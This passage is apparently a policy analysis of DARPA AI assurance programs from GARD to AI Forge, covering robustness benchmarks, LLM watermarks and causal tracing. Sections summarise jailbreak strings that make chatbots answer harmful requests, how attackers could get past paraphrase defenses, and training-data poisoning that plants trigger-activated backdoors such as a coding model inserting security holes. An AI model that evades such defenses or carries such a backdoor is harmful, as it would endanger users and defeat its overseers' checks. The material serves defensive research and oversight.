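GARD closed roughly on schedule. If it started in December 2019, its 48 months ended in November 2023. DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024) reports that budget documents showed the program winding down in fiscal year 2024, which ran from October 2023 to September 2024. The Pentagon requested $10 million in funding for that year and nothing for 2025. DARPA does not seem to have announced an exact closing date.

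On March 27, 2024, Matt Turek, who had managed Explainable AI and was then deputy director of DARPA's information office, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns (CSIS transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, 2024). He added that DARPA had given some of the tools to CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, which could adapt them to military needs.

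Turek described a delivery and a possible use, but he did not name a military system that had become harder to deceive. The evidence of adoption is stronger for the XAI Toolkit, which CDAO paid a company to maintain.

He also gave no figures. DARPA does not appear to have published DFOM or DIBD scores for any phase, so outsiders can't check whether the teams met their targets. They probably missed the final target for images, because a DFOM above 0.95 against white-box attacks would have been far ahead of anything on the public leaderboards, and DARPA would have had good reason to announce it. "State of the art" is also a modest claim when the best methods still fail often.

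The missing scores are a loss for other researchers. DARPA had paid for an independent evaluator, a shared test system and common numerical goals, which is more than most of the field had. A table of results, including failures, would have shown which approaches to physical attacks, audio and video deserved more work.

In March 2025 DARPA returned to the problem from the attacker's side, calling for proposals for *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*. The program is meant to develop tools and a team to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems in realistic tests, work that GARD's rules had excluded.

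### How robust are image classifiers now?

Image classifiers have become much harder to fool since 2018 but are still easy to fool by any ordinary standard of security. In April 2026, the best model on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard correctly classified 93.68 percent of pictures when they were unaltered and 73.71 percent under attack. An attacker could therefore turn its answer from right to wrong on about a fifth of all pictures by making changes that are hard to see.

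This model has a DFOM of 0.78 and a DIBD of 1.67 by GARD's formulas, with the undefended classifier and the Madry defense as comparisons. It would meet the DFOM target for the second phase, which was due to end in May 2022, but miss the other second-phase target and both final ones. The comparison is only approximate, because the models differ in size and GARD's scenarios included physical attacks that the leaderboard does not test.

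The best result rose from 44 percent in 2018 to almost 66 percent in October 2020, before GARD's first phase was due to end. It took nearly four more years to rise another eight points. The leaderboard doesn't list who funded each defense, so it doesn't show how much GARD contributed, but progress was slow in the period when the program should have had the most effect.

The leading model comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They studied how robustness depends on model size, the amount of training data and the quality of the artificial images added to that data. They trained their best model using 300 million artificial images, while CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training images. They found that earlier researchers had used computing power inefficiently, and they beat the previous record with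 20 percent less computing power for training.

The same analysis predicts that robustness will rise slowly and then level off at about 90 percent. To find out why, Bartoldson and colleagues showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90 percent. Some attacks had changed a picture so much that it no longer matched its original label, so a model that gave a different answer was not really making a mistake.

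GARD's final target, a DFOM of 0.95, requires an accuracy under attack of 0.95 × 94.78, or 90.0 percent, on CIFAR-10. By this estimate, that is roughly the highest score either a model or a person could achieve on the test. DARPA could not have known this in 2019, and it normally sets ambitious goals, but the result suggests that part of the remaining gap is due to the test rather than the models.

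Models are less accurate under attack on harder classification tasks. With 100 classes instead of ten, the best model on RobustBench is only 42.66 percent accurate under attack. On ImageNet, which has far more photographs and 1,000 classes, Bunzel reports 62.12 percent for the best model, though the attacker may change each value by only 4 steps. DARPA wanted GARD's image tests to be on ImageNet's scale.

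Robustness also makes models less accurate on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared 186 defended models with undefended ones and found that the defended ImageNet models were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate than undefended models of the same design. The most robust of these defended models correctly classifies 78.8 percent of unaltered photographs, compared with 91.0 percent for the best undefended model.

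This cost helps to explain why a military office might leave a working defense on the shelf. Suppose that an attack always fools the best undefended model and that all mistakes are equally bad. If a share *q* of the pictures has been attacked, the two models are equally accurate overall when

91.0 × (1 − q) = 78.8 × (1 − q) + 62.1 × q

which gives a *q* of about 0.16. The defended model makes fewer mistakes only if more than about one picture in six has been attacked. In peacetime hardly any will have been. But an enemy would choose the pictures where a mistake does most damage, such as the one that shows a missile launcher, so a user might sensibly accept lower average accuracy. That depends on the mission, and a leaderboard cannot decide it.

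Little progress has been visible since 2024. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024. Researchers may have reached the limits that Bartoldson and colleagues predicted, or moved on to language models.

It is also unclear how far robust classifiers have learned to recognize objects as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the best robust ImageNet models on 1,008 pictures, each made by an image generator so that two of the models confidently disagreed about it. One model might answer "container ship" and the other "garbage truck". Sixty people then chose between the same two labels. Each model agreed with them about half the time, largely because of the study's design. The two models always gave different answers, so exactly one of them matched any given person,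 and the average had to be close to 50 percent.

A fairer test used 17 other robust models that were not used to create the pictures. They agreed with an individual person 67.3 percent of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The pictures were deliberately difficult, and the gap would be smaller on ordinary photographs. But an attacker can also look for difficult pictures, and need not stay within 4 steps of an existing one.

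## DARPA assurance research after large language models arrived

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Explainable AI had passed its scheduled end and GARD had about a year left. DARPA had designed both programs around other kinds of model, but some of their money still went to research on language models. Readers can check this in the acknowledgments at the end of a paper, where researchers usually name their funders, often with a contract number. An acknowledgment doesn't show how much of the work a program paid for or who chose the topic.

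### Watermarks for machine-written text

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, a group led from the University of Maryland published a way to recognize text written by a language model. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, hide a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It scores every token in its vocabulary and usually picks one with a high score. The watermark changes this slightly:

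1. Use the previous token to set a random number generator.
2. Let the generator divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. Add a small bonus to the score of every green token.
4. Pick the next token as usual.

Anyone who knows the rule can recreate the lists and count the green tokens, without access to the model. The test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(T γ (1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens, T is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of the vocabulary on the green list. In one example, γ is a quarter, so an ordinary writer would use about 9 green tokens in a passage of 36. The watermarked passage has 28. That gives a z above 7, which chance would produce less than once in a trillion passages.

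A threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 3 human passages in 100,000. In one test, the detector found 98.4 percent of watermarked passages of about 200 tokens. It mostly missed passages in which the model had little choice of words, such as near-copies of text it had memorized. Rewording also weakens the watermark, and the method works only if the model's operator uses it.

The acknowledgments credit GARD and eight other sources of support, including Navy and Air Force research programs, the National Science Foundation, Amazon, Capital One and the foundation Open Philanthropy. The GARD agreement number contains the fiscal year 2020, so DARPA signed it well before ChatGPT existed. A follow-up, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (June 2023), lists the same agreement and funders.

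GARD therefore funded work on language models quickly. But DARPA had set up the program to protect models from deceptive inputs, while a watermark helps people who might be deceived by a model's output.

### Image-era defenses on chatbots

Four of the six watermark researchers also worked on a study much closer to GARD's subject. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) took the main types of defense from earlier research, most of it on images, and tried them on chatbots. The attacks were automatically generated strings of text that made a chatbot answer harmful requests it would normally refuse.

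The simplest defense was a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. It caught practically all of the attacks, which looked like gibberish, but it also flagged between 6 and 9 percent of ordinary requests, depending on the version of the filter. Another defense had a second model paraphrase each request before it reached the chatbot. On the chatbot Vicuna, this cut the attack's success rate from 79 percent to 5 percent, the same rate as with no attack. It also lowered the quality of the chatbots' ordinary answers by roughly a tenth.

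GARD's first measure, the share of lost performance that a defense recovers, can also be applied here. If a refusal counts as a correct answer, paraphrasing scores 1.0 on Vicuna and 0.97 on another chatbot, Guanaco, so both results would meet GARD's final target of 0.95. But the measure ignores the loss of quality, and nobody had designed these attacks to get past the paraphraser. Jain and colleagues showed that an attacker with full access to the paraphraser could get an attack through it.

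Adversarial training, the most promising defense when GARD began, did not transfer to language models. It requires a new attack at every training step, and an attack on a language model takes thousands of model evaluations, while an image attack may need only one. Jain and colleagues instead trained on harmful requests that people had written, but attacks still succeeded about 95 percent of the time. They also proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget rather than the size of the attacker's changes. Image researchers assume that the attacker can make only small changes because a person might notice large ones, but nobody inspects most of what users type into a chatbot.

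These results suggest that GARD's way of measuring defenses was more durable than the defenses. Although the paper's subject fits GARD well, its September 2023 version names no funder, so it is not evidence that GARD paid for the work.

### From image units to facts in GPT

DARPA's Explainable AI money reached language model research less directly, through David Bau, one of the MIT researchers behind network dissection, a technique for labeling a network's artificial neurons. The first paper on the technique, *Network Dissection* (2017), dates from April, a month before the program's kickoff, so the program did not produce the original idea. An extended version from that November, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), credits an Explainable AI contract among other funders. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) credits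 the same contract.

That contract number appears again in a study of language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. They used a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times:

1. Give the model the start of a sentence about the Space Needle and record its internal activity as it answers "Seattle".
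2. Run it again, but add noise to the words "Space Needle", so that "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but restore one piece of the original internal activity.

If the restored piece makes "Seattle" likely again, it probably carries the fact. The indirect effect of a piece of activity *h* is

IE = P(answer | noise, *h* restored) − P(answer | noise)

The researchers did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single internal state in the fifteenth layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of that effect came from the layers' feed-forward modules, which process each token separately, and little from the attention modules, which move information between tokens.

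If a model stores a fact in a particular place, it should be possible to change the fact there. Meng and colleagues therefore developed ROME, which makes a small calculated change to the weights of one feed-forward module, for instance so that the model's output puts the Space Needle in Paris. On a standard test of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Ordinary retraining of one layer did almost as well, at 99.6 percent, but the new fact carried over to a reworded question only 47 percent of the time. The researchers report that ROME's edits carry over to rewordings and leave other facts intact, while earlier methods did only one or the other.

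GPT-2 XL is very small by current standards, but it has the same basic architecture as later language models. Unlike network dissection, causal tracing also tests whether a piece of internal activity affects the answer.

Two of the paper's four authors had support from the Explainable AI contract and from another DARPA program, SAIL-ON, which studies how AI can cope with unfamiliar situations. The contract number contains the fiscal year 2018, four years before the paper appeared. Open Philanthropy also provided funding. This line of work is interpretability research for experts, whereas DARPA had designed the Explainable AI program to help ordinary users.

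### Four programs designed after 2021

DARPA has also started new assurance programs. Only one of the four has generative AI as its main subject.

| Program | Call or announcement | Schedule | Program manager | Treatment of language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANSR | June 3, 2022 | Three phases | Sandeep Neema, then Alvaro Velasquez | Seeks an alternative to purely data-driven models |
| AI Quantified | May 29, 2024 | Work apparently began in mid-2025 | Patrick Shafto | Main subject, with other generative AI |
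| SABER | March 12, 2025 | 24 months | Nathaniel Bastian | Excluded |
| CLARA | February 10, 2026 | 24 months | Benjamin Grosof | Seeks an alternative to adding reasoning tools to them |

### ANSR and CLARA: learning combined with logic

ANSR stands for Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning. In the call for proposals, DARPA (2022) described machine learning as opaque, fragile and dependent on "unsustainable" amounts of data and computing power. Older systems that reason with explicit rules are easier to assure, but they cope badly with an uncertain world. ANSR is meant to combine the strengths of both.

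Suppose a drone has to choose a landing site. A neural network identifies what the camera sees, and a logical component applies the rule that the drone must not land near people. Engineers can prove that the logical component always applies this rule correctly. But if the network overlooks a person standing in shadow, the proof still holds and the drone lands in the wrong place. The approach reduces how much of the system engineers have to trust without proof, but they still have to trust the network.

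Neema, who had designed Assured Autonomy, was also ANSR's first manager, according to ExecutiveGov's *DARPA Seeking Proposals for ANSR Program to Improve Trustworthy AI* (2022). He left DARPA about three months after the call. DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023) announced the selected teams on September 25, 2023, almost 16 months after the call, though work may have started earlier. Velasquez was in charge by then. Potomac Officers Club's *DARPA Names Teams to Undertake Artificial Intelligence Assurance Projects* reports that there were four teams. One was SRI International, which had also worked on Explainable AI. SRI's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* lists its share of the funding as $5.4 million. DARPA does not appear to have published results for the program as a whole.

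In 2026 DARPA returned to much the same idea with Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering, or CLARA. By then, language models had become the main alternative. DARPA's *CLARA* criticizes the industry for "tacking" reasoning tools onto a language model, which the agency considers a weak form of assurance. CLARA's teams are to build systems from many small learning and reasoning components, so that a person can follow the logical proof behind a conclusion. Grosof presented the program to bidders nine days after the call, in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)* (2026).

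Intelligence Community News' *DARPA seeks CLARA concepts* reports that the program has two phases, a feasibility study and a proof of concept. They last 24 months in total, and a team can receive up to $2 million, less than half of SRI's share of ANSR. DARPA has not announced any results, which is unsurprising because the program was due to start in June 2026.

Neither program is mainly about making existing language models safer. Both share the risk that success would produce a different kind of AI, and the companies that build frontier models would have to change their approach to benefit from it.

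### AI Quantified: guarantees about what a model can do

AI Quantified (AIQ) is the program that deals most directly with current models. DARPA (2024) cited the spread of large language models as a reason for the program when announcing it. DARPA's *AIQ* criticizes the usual practice of testing AI systems with quizzes designed like those for people, because a model that answers a question correctly may fail when someone rewords the question.

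Suppose a model answers 1,000 randomly chosen questions and gets all of them right. If its true error rate were *p*, the probability of this result would be (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls below 5 percent once *p* is above about 0.003. An engineer can therefore be 95 percent confident that the model is wrong on fewer than 3 in 1,000 questions drawn from the same source as the test. The result gives no guarantee about reworded questions, let alone about what soldiers will ask in a crisis.

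AIQ's teams are looking for mathematics that would justify the wider conclusion. In its call, DARPA distinguishes three levels of guarantee: for a specific problem, for a class of problems and for what it calls a "natural class". According to NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, the theory teams must derive results about how a model's abilities generalize, check them by experiment and write software that demonstrates them. DARPA is also working with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which could help the results spread beyond the military.

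Kitware, which maintains the XAI Toolkit, is helping to build the tests. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes software that generates new text and image tasks, including deliberately difficult ones unlike a model's training data. The company planned to present it at a workshop in December 2025.

DARPA's program page doesn't list the program's length or any results. The best public sign of progress is a 2026 conference talk in which the manager took stock "after one year", which suggests that funded work began in about mid-2025. Shafto writes in the abstract of *Combining theory and benchmarks* that there is still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment", which shows how far AIQ has to go. A useful guarantee might also require assumptions about future users that nobody can verify, a problem Assured Autonomy's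 researchers already had with their proofs.

### SABER: attacks on military AI in the field

SABER is meant to supply some of the evidence about real military systems that GARD did not collect. DARPA's *SABER* calls the security risks of AI on the battlefield "largely unknown", because researchers have mostly tested attacks in controlled conditions. The program will set up a red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses, and use it to test ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years.

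DARPA plans two nine-month exercises, each with experiments at the end of months 1, 3, 6 and 9. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make a drone fail its mission. DARPA will combine the performers it selects with government specialists in a single team. That team is supposed to keep adding new techniques as they emerge, a clear improvement on GARD, which tested defenses only against published attacks.

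DARPA measures the red team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (θ_P P + θ_T T + θ_C C)

where P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, T and C are the time and cost of preparing the attack on a common scale, and the weights θ add up to 1. DARPA wants R to rise by 20 percent by the third experiment of each exercise and hopes for 40 percent by the fourth.

R can reach that goal without any more damage to the vehicle. With equal weights and a starting value of 0.9 for P, T and C, R is 1.11. If the team becomes faster and cheaper, so that T and C fall to 0.5 while P stays the same, R rises to 1.58, an increase of 42 percent. Cheaper attacks are dangerous, but a commander would want to see the three figures separately. DARPA's briefing also seems to contain an error. For the drone, it lists the mission failure rate where the formula needs the success rate under attack.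 Taken literally, this would lower the red team's score whenever its attacks caused more missions to fail.

SABER does not cover language models. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions* (2025) tells bidders to expect small models that classify what a sensor detects, and rules out generative ones. That is sensible for a drone, which has limited onboard computing power. The program also excludes work on defenses, though the red team will share its findings with the vehicles' developers.

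Explainable AI and GARD were open research, but SABER is classified at the Secret level. Participants in the exercises need security clearances, lead contractors must be able to store secret data before they receive an award, and DARPA must approve any publication. DARPA has not published any findings from SABER, and outsiders may never see most of them.

### Are the newer programs faster?

DARPA planned 24 months each for SABER and CLARA, half the 48 months it had planned for each of Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD. CLARA's planned starting delay was also shorter, at 132 days compared with 272 for Explainable AI. DARPA (2026) postponed the proposal deadline by a week, to April 17, and planned to begin work on June 22. Most of the time saved was after the deadline, because DARPA allowed 66 days to choose the teams and sign agreements, which had taken about six months in 2016 and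 2017.

CLARA was faster because DARPA used a fast-track route for small projects and made awards only as lightly regulated "other transactions". In exchange, the program is smaller. Two million dollars can pay for new algorithms and a demonstration, but probably not for experiments on thousands of people or tests on an aircraft.

There is no sign that DARPA has sped up its assurance programs in general. AIQ seems to have taken about a year to go from announcement to funded work, and ANSR's teams became public even later in the process. After DARPA extended SABER's deadline to May 20, 2025, bidders had ten weeks to write their proposals, about as long as DARPA allowed for its earlier programs. The agency can evidently start assurance research in about four months when the awards are small. In AI Forge, its 2026 effort with the National Science Foundation, it is trying research cycles of only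 six months.

### Who steered the shift to language models?

The watermark paper appeared two months after ChatGPT's release. DARPA announced AIQ 18 months after the release, and work on it seems to have started about a year later. Capable researchers whom DARPA was already funding were therefore working on the new models more than two years before work began under a program designed for them. On this evidence, the most adaptable part of DARPA's approach was the freedom it gave the researchers it funded.

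DARPA deserves some credit for that. A stricter funder could have barred a group hired to work on deceptive inputs from studying watermarks, or an image researcher from studying GPT. DARPA had also picked people who could change subject quickly and do important work on the new one.

But DARPA probably did not direct the change. The simpler explanation is that good researchers followed their field and DARPA did not stop them. No public document appears to show a manager asking either group to move to language models, adding a language-model target or transferring money for that purpose. Both groups had other funders, and Open Philanthropy, which supports research on AI risk, helped fund both lines of work. Bau and his collaborators had begun studying the inside of networks before Explainable AI started. In early 2023, much of the field was turning to language models, regardless of who funded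 the work.

These papers are also a favorable sample. They are well known because they succeeded, and they come from two research groups, while Explainable AI alone had eleven teams. They show that assurance funding could support research on language models, but not how often it did.

The distinction matters for a state safety project because researchers tend to move toward new, publishable questions. If a government needs someone to spend three years checking a dull but critical safeguard, it has to direct the work rather than rely on researchers' curiosity. Secrecy would also make the looser approach harder. The Maryland group could change subject and publish within weeks because its research was open. SABER's performers need DARPA's approval to publish, and they work toward exercises on vehicles that DARPA has chosen.

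## AI Forge and its six-month research cycle, 2025–2026

DARPA runs AI Forge with the National Science Foundation (NSF). The program combines open university research with an agenda that the government sets and revises every six months. It covers interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which is a system's ability to keep working properly under attack.

The White House asked for the program in one sentence of its AI Action Plan of July 2025. *AI Forge*, DARPA's first report on the program's research challenges, includes that sentence in a footnote. DARPA was to lead the program in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI standards center. The center's name now ends in "Super Intelligence", probably because the federal government has adopted that term in place of "artificial intelligence", as Terrill (2026) reports in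 *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

### From the Action Plan to the first call

In January 2026, about six months after the Action Plan, DARPA held a workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen military and intelligence agencies. They agreed on a list of unsolved problems, which DARPA published on June 1, ten months after the White House's request. DARPA's launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026), does not name the companies.

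On the same day, DARPA issued a request for information, *AI Forge Program* (2026), asking universities what they could contribute. They had three weeks to describe their expertise, computers and contracting. One question was whether a university had ever signed a government subcontract within 30 days of being chosen and, if not, what had caused the delay. DARPA evidently expected university lawyers to slow the process. It received nearly 130 responses.

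The first call for proposals followed that summer. It had closed by late August, according to *AI Forge*, a page by GovSignals, the company that runs the program's website.

Nobody appears to have announced any awards since then. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published results. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the page for the second cycle, names no winners from the first, and neither DARPA nor NSF seems to have named any by early December. Some agreements may exist that nobody has publicized, since announcements can come long after a call. Intel announced its selection for GARD 14 months after that program's call.

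More than sixteen months have passed since the Action Plan. Explainable AI took at least sixteen months to get from an idea to a kickoff meeting, so AI Forge has not been faster so far, despite a direct request from the White House. Most of that time passed before the call, while DARPA consulted companies and agencies, so measuring the starting delay only from the call would leave out most of it.

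### How the forum chooses a project

DARPA does not contract with the universities directly. It works through a forum of universities, companies and government agencies, and a nonprofit, Riverside Research, administers the calls and signs the subcontracts. A proposal goes through these steps:

1. A university joins the forum, which does not require an existing federal contract.
2. Riverside Research posts a call, and the university submits a five-page abstract on one of the challenges.
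3. The program's governing council reviews the abstracts and invites some of the teams to a pitch day.
4. The teams present their projects, in person or by video, and the council picks the winners.
5. Riverside Research negotiates a subcontract with each winner's university.
6. The team works for 12 months and then demonstrates its results to the council.

In *Frontier AI for National Security*, program manager Marge (2026) says DARPA leads the council, with NSF as co-lead. Two boards advise it, one from the AI companies and one from the national security agencies.

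DARPA normally relies on one manager's judgment to avoid the compromises of committees, but in AI Forge a workshop had to reach consensus on the problems and a council chooses the projects. That probably makes it easier to find users for the results, but eccentric proposals will have fewer chances.

Each university may submit only one abstract per cycle, whether it is the Massachusetts Institute of Technology or the University of Central Arkansas. If an institution sends several, Riverside Research forwards only the first that meets the rules. A university with five good interpretability groups therefore has to choose among their proposals first, and its administration must sign a letter endorsing the one selected. The rule keeps the council's workload small, but it gives part of the selection to university administrators, who may know little about AI safety. Researchers who aren't selected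 can still join other universities' teams as co-leaders, with no limit on how many.

DARPA expects to make "several" awards a year. If all 129 institutions applied and six won, fewer than one in twenty would succeed.

In June DARPA planned to pay between $750,000 and $3 million or more per project. The first cycle capped awards at $1.5 million, including salaries and overhead, with computing budgeted separately. That is not small compared with DARPA's other recent programs, such as CLARA, whose limit works out to $1 million a year per team.

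### When to expect the first results

Marge's slides contrast AI Forge's "6-month venture cycles" with "multi-year, rigid government procurement". But six months is the time between calls, and each project lasts a year, so the council will choose a second group of projects, and perhaps a third, before it sees the first group's final results.

The earliest date for those results depends on how long DARPA and Riverside Research take to choose the teams and sign the agreements. The first call had closed by late August 2026, so the timings in the table run from then.

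| Time from deadline to start of work | Work starts | Final demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the contracting time DARPA asked universities about | September 2026 | September 2027 |
| 66 days, as DARPA planned for CLARA | October 2026 | October 2027 |
| About six months, as for Explainable AI | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The demonstrations could take place in September 2027 at roughly the earliest, since no project was active in late August 2026, but that date is unrealistic because 30 days leave no time for reviews or a pitch day. To hold them in October 2027, DARPA would have to match the pace of its fastest recent program. If work begins in December 2026, the demonstrations will come in December 2027, almost two and a half years after the Action Plan. Individual papers could appear sooner, since DARPA treats the projects as fundamental research.

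### Compared with a four-year program

| | Explainable AI, Assured Autonomy and GARD | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the work | 48 months, in phases | 12 months |
| Research goals | Set in one call, which the manager can revise | New list every six months |
| Choice of teams | Program manager | Governing council |
| Who can lead a team | Universities and companies | US universities and military academies |
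| Models | Mostly small ones | Frontier models, through the cloud |
| Results | Some public tools | Open-source license expected for all project results |

AI Forge adapts mainly through new research questions, while the older programs relied on managers to redirect teams already at work. Few public records show managers doing so. Changes to AI Forge's list of questions are easier to check because they follow a fixed schedule, and they do not require an official to admit that the original goals were out of date.

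Access to frontier models addresses a weakness of the earlier programs, whose researchers worked mostly with much smaller models. Google Research helped build GARD's testing tools, but Explainable AI's teams had no partner among the big commercial laboratories. Academic budgets rarely cover experiments on frontier models. AI Forge pays for computing in addition to the award and has set no fixed limit per project, though applicants must justify their estimates.

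The licensing rule is also stricter than before. Teams should release their results under a permissive license such as Apache 2.0, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software. DARPA told universities not to respond to its request for information if they could not accept shared intellectual property.

The design is weaker on evaluation. GARD had numerical targets, an independent evaluator and a shared test system. The AI Forge challenges have no numerical targets, and the teams present their final results to the council that selected them. Marge's plans include shared infrastructure for testing, which could become the independent check the program needs, but DARPA has not explained how the infrastructure will work.

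### Finding the causes of a model's decisions

DARPA's first list contained 15 challenges, five in each of the three areas. One of the interpretability challenges is to scale up methods that identify which parts of a model cause its behavior.

Many current methods only find features that correlate with a model's decision. Suppose a ship-screening model flags a freighter as a likely smuggler, and researchers notice that one group of its artificial neurons is active whenever the model flags a ship. The group may help cause the flag, or it may respond to the same evidence. To find out, the researchers run the model on the freighter again with the group's activity set to its level for an innocent ship. If the flag disappears, the group helped to cause it. The causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL used similar logic.

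DARPA wants operators to use such findings to predict how a model will behave, including under stress. An operator might need to know how the screening model will treat a ship whose radio transponder has failed. A good test would be to write down predictions for several hundred new cases, based only on the mechanisms researchers have found, and then run the model to see how many were right.

This is hard to do at scale because several groups of neurons in a network can do the same job. Switching off just one of them then changes nothing, so each looks irrelevant, and researchers have to test combinations. A network with 10,000 groups needs 10,000 tests to switch off each group once, but about 50 million to switch off every pair. A group's role may also change from one input to the next.

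The work also requires access to a model's internal activity. Marge lists credits for frontier models among the program's resources, but credits usually buy only a model's answers. DARPA does not appear to have said whether companies will let the teams look inside their models. If they do not, the teams will have to study models with published weights and hope that the findings carry over to the companies' models.

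DARPA has become more careful about AI explanations since its Explainable AI call, in which it suggested storytelling as a way to explain models. It now warns that automated explanations can become "fluent but unfaithful narratives" that lead people to trust a model too much, and it asks for continuous checks on whether the explanations are true.

### Living with poisoned training data

Another challenge, in adversarial robustness, is to make models resilient when an attacker has tampered with their training data. The attacker may want to install a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only in response to a particular trigger. For example, a coding model might write safe software unless the user mentions a certain military unit, in which case it would add a security hole. Ordinary tests would not reveal this unless a tester happened to mention the unit.

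GARD also studied poisoned data, but language models have made the problem harder because they learn from enormous collections of internet text. DARPA considers it probably impossible to guarantee that such a collection is clean, and warns that a small, constant number of manipulated files may be enough to poison a model, however large the collection.

If the number of bad files needed to install a backdoor stays constant as a collection grows, random inspection becomes less likely to find one. Suppose, for example, that 500 bad files are enough and an auditor inspects 10,000 files at random. In a collection of one million files, the auditor has a better than 99 percent chance of finding at least one bad file. In a collection of one billion, the chance is about half of one percent. Both figures assume that the auditor can recognize a bad file, which a careful attacker will try to prevent.

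DARPA therefore wants methods that work even if nobody finds the bad files. It suggests limiting how much any suspect part of the data can influence the model, training models in ways that resist poisoning, and developing tests sensitive enough to reveal a backdoor from the model's behavior.

For small classifiers, developers can already prove that a certain number of bad training files won't change a result. They divide the data into, say, 101 separate groups, train one model on each and let the models vote. A bad file can corrupt only the model that learned from it. If 70 models vote for "tank" and 31 for "truck", an attacker needs at least 20 bad files to reverse the result. But building a frontier model this way would be very expensive, and each of the 101 models would learn from only about 1 percent of the data. The challenge is to get a comparable guarantee at a reasonable cost.

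The remaining area, AI control, concerns ways of making AI systems do what people intend and of correcting them when they do not.

### What the second cycle changed

DARPA promised to revise the challenges every six months and seems to have done so. GovSignals shows a second list, with a notice that the next schedule would appear on October 23. The second list is shorter than the first but adds a fourth area, AI assurance.

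| Area | Challenges in the first cycle | Challenges in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 5 | 2 |
| AI control | 5 | 3 |
| Adversarial robustness | 5 | 2 |
| AI assurance | None | 2 |

One of the two assurance challenges is to verify scientific results from AI systems that know more than human experts. DARPA had listed largely the same problem under interpretability in the first cycle, where it fitted poorly. A biologist needs a way to check whether an AI's proposed experiment is sound, but may not need to understand the model that produced it.

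The other is to keep the case for trusting a system up to date as its mission and surroundings change. Assured Autonomy pursued this goal, "continual assurance", for vehicles with a few learned parts. It will be much harder for a general-purpose model whose users keep finding new tasks for it.

The interpretability challenges have also become more practical. The first list covered how to explain and audit models at scale, while the second covers how to detect failures early enough for someone to act and how to establish what caused them. Resilience to poisoned data no longer has its own challenge, but a broader one covers keeping AI systems secure and available after an attacker has compromised them.

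The council is updating its questions in response to the wider field and its members' needs, which is useful when models change quickly. But these changes can't draw on final results from the program's own first-cycle experiments, because no project had time to finish.

### Is a year long enough?

Basic research often takes longer than 12 months, as the earlier programs' best work on language models suggests. The study of facts in GPT-2 XL drew on a contract about four years old. The watermark came quickly, but from an established team that already had DARPA funding.

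A one-year award can pay a strong group to finish something or apply its existing skills to a new problem, but it is much less suited to building a new group. A professor who wins an award in late autumn has already missed that year's intake of doctoral students, and a student who arrives the following autumn will have only a few months before the money runs out. The lead researcher must spend at least 20 percent of their time on the project, so most of the daily work will fall to people already in the group.

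Frequent revisions to the list of research questions could make this worse. GovSignals lists no step after the final demonstration, and universities that aren't selected can try again only if their idea fits the new list. A method that looks promising after a year may no longer match any of the questions. DARPA could fix this cheaply by reserving money to extend the best projects, and NSF could take over some of them.

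### Who may not take part

The eligibility rules exclude national laboratories, federally funded research centers and university-affiliated research centers, even as subcontractors. Johns Hopkins University can apply, but its Applied Physics Laboratory, a large defense research center, cannot. The rule may have surprised some universities, because in June DARPA had asked them to describe their agreements with such centers, which could supply engineers for work that needs a lot of computing.

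Excluding the national laboratories probably does little harm in the first cycle. The research is unclassified and runs in the cloud, so the laboratories' secure buildings and supercomputers would not be a great advantage. Their absence will matter more when someone has to test the methods on classified data or real weapons.

The limits on who can take part may be a bigger drawback. Only US citizens and permanent residents can lead or co-lead a project. Someone on an H-1B work visa can serve as technical lead but not as a named co-leader, and every foreign participant needs approval before the pitch phase. The Explainable AI program, by comparison, was open to researchers in Amsterdam and Delhi. Companies and consultants can join a university's team with Riverside Research's permission. Independent AI safety organizations can take part this way, but they can't propose their own projects.

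### Whose safety problems?

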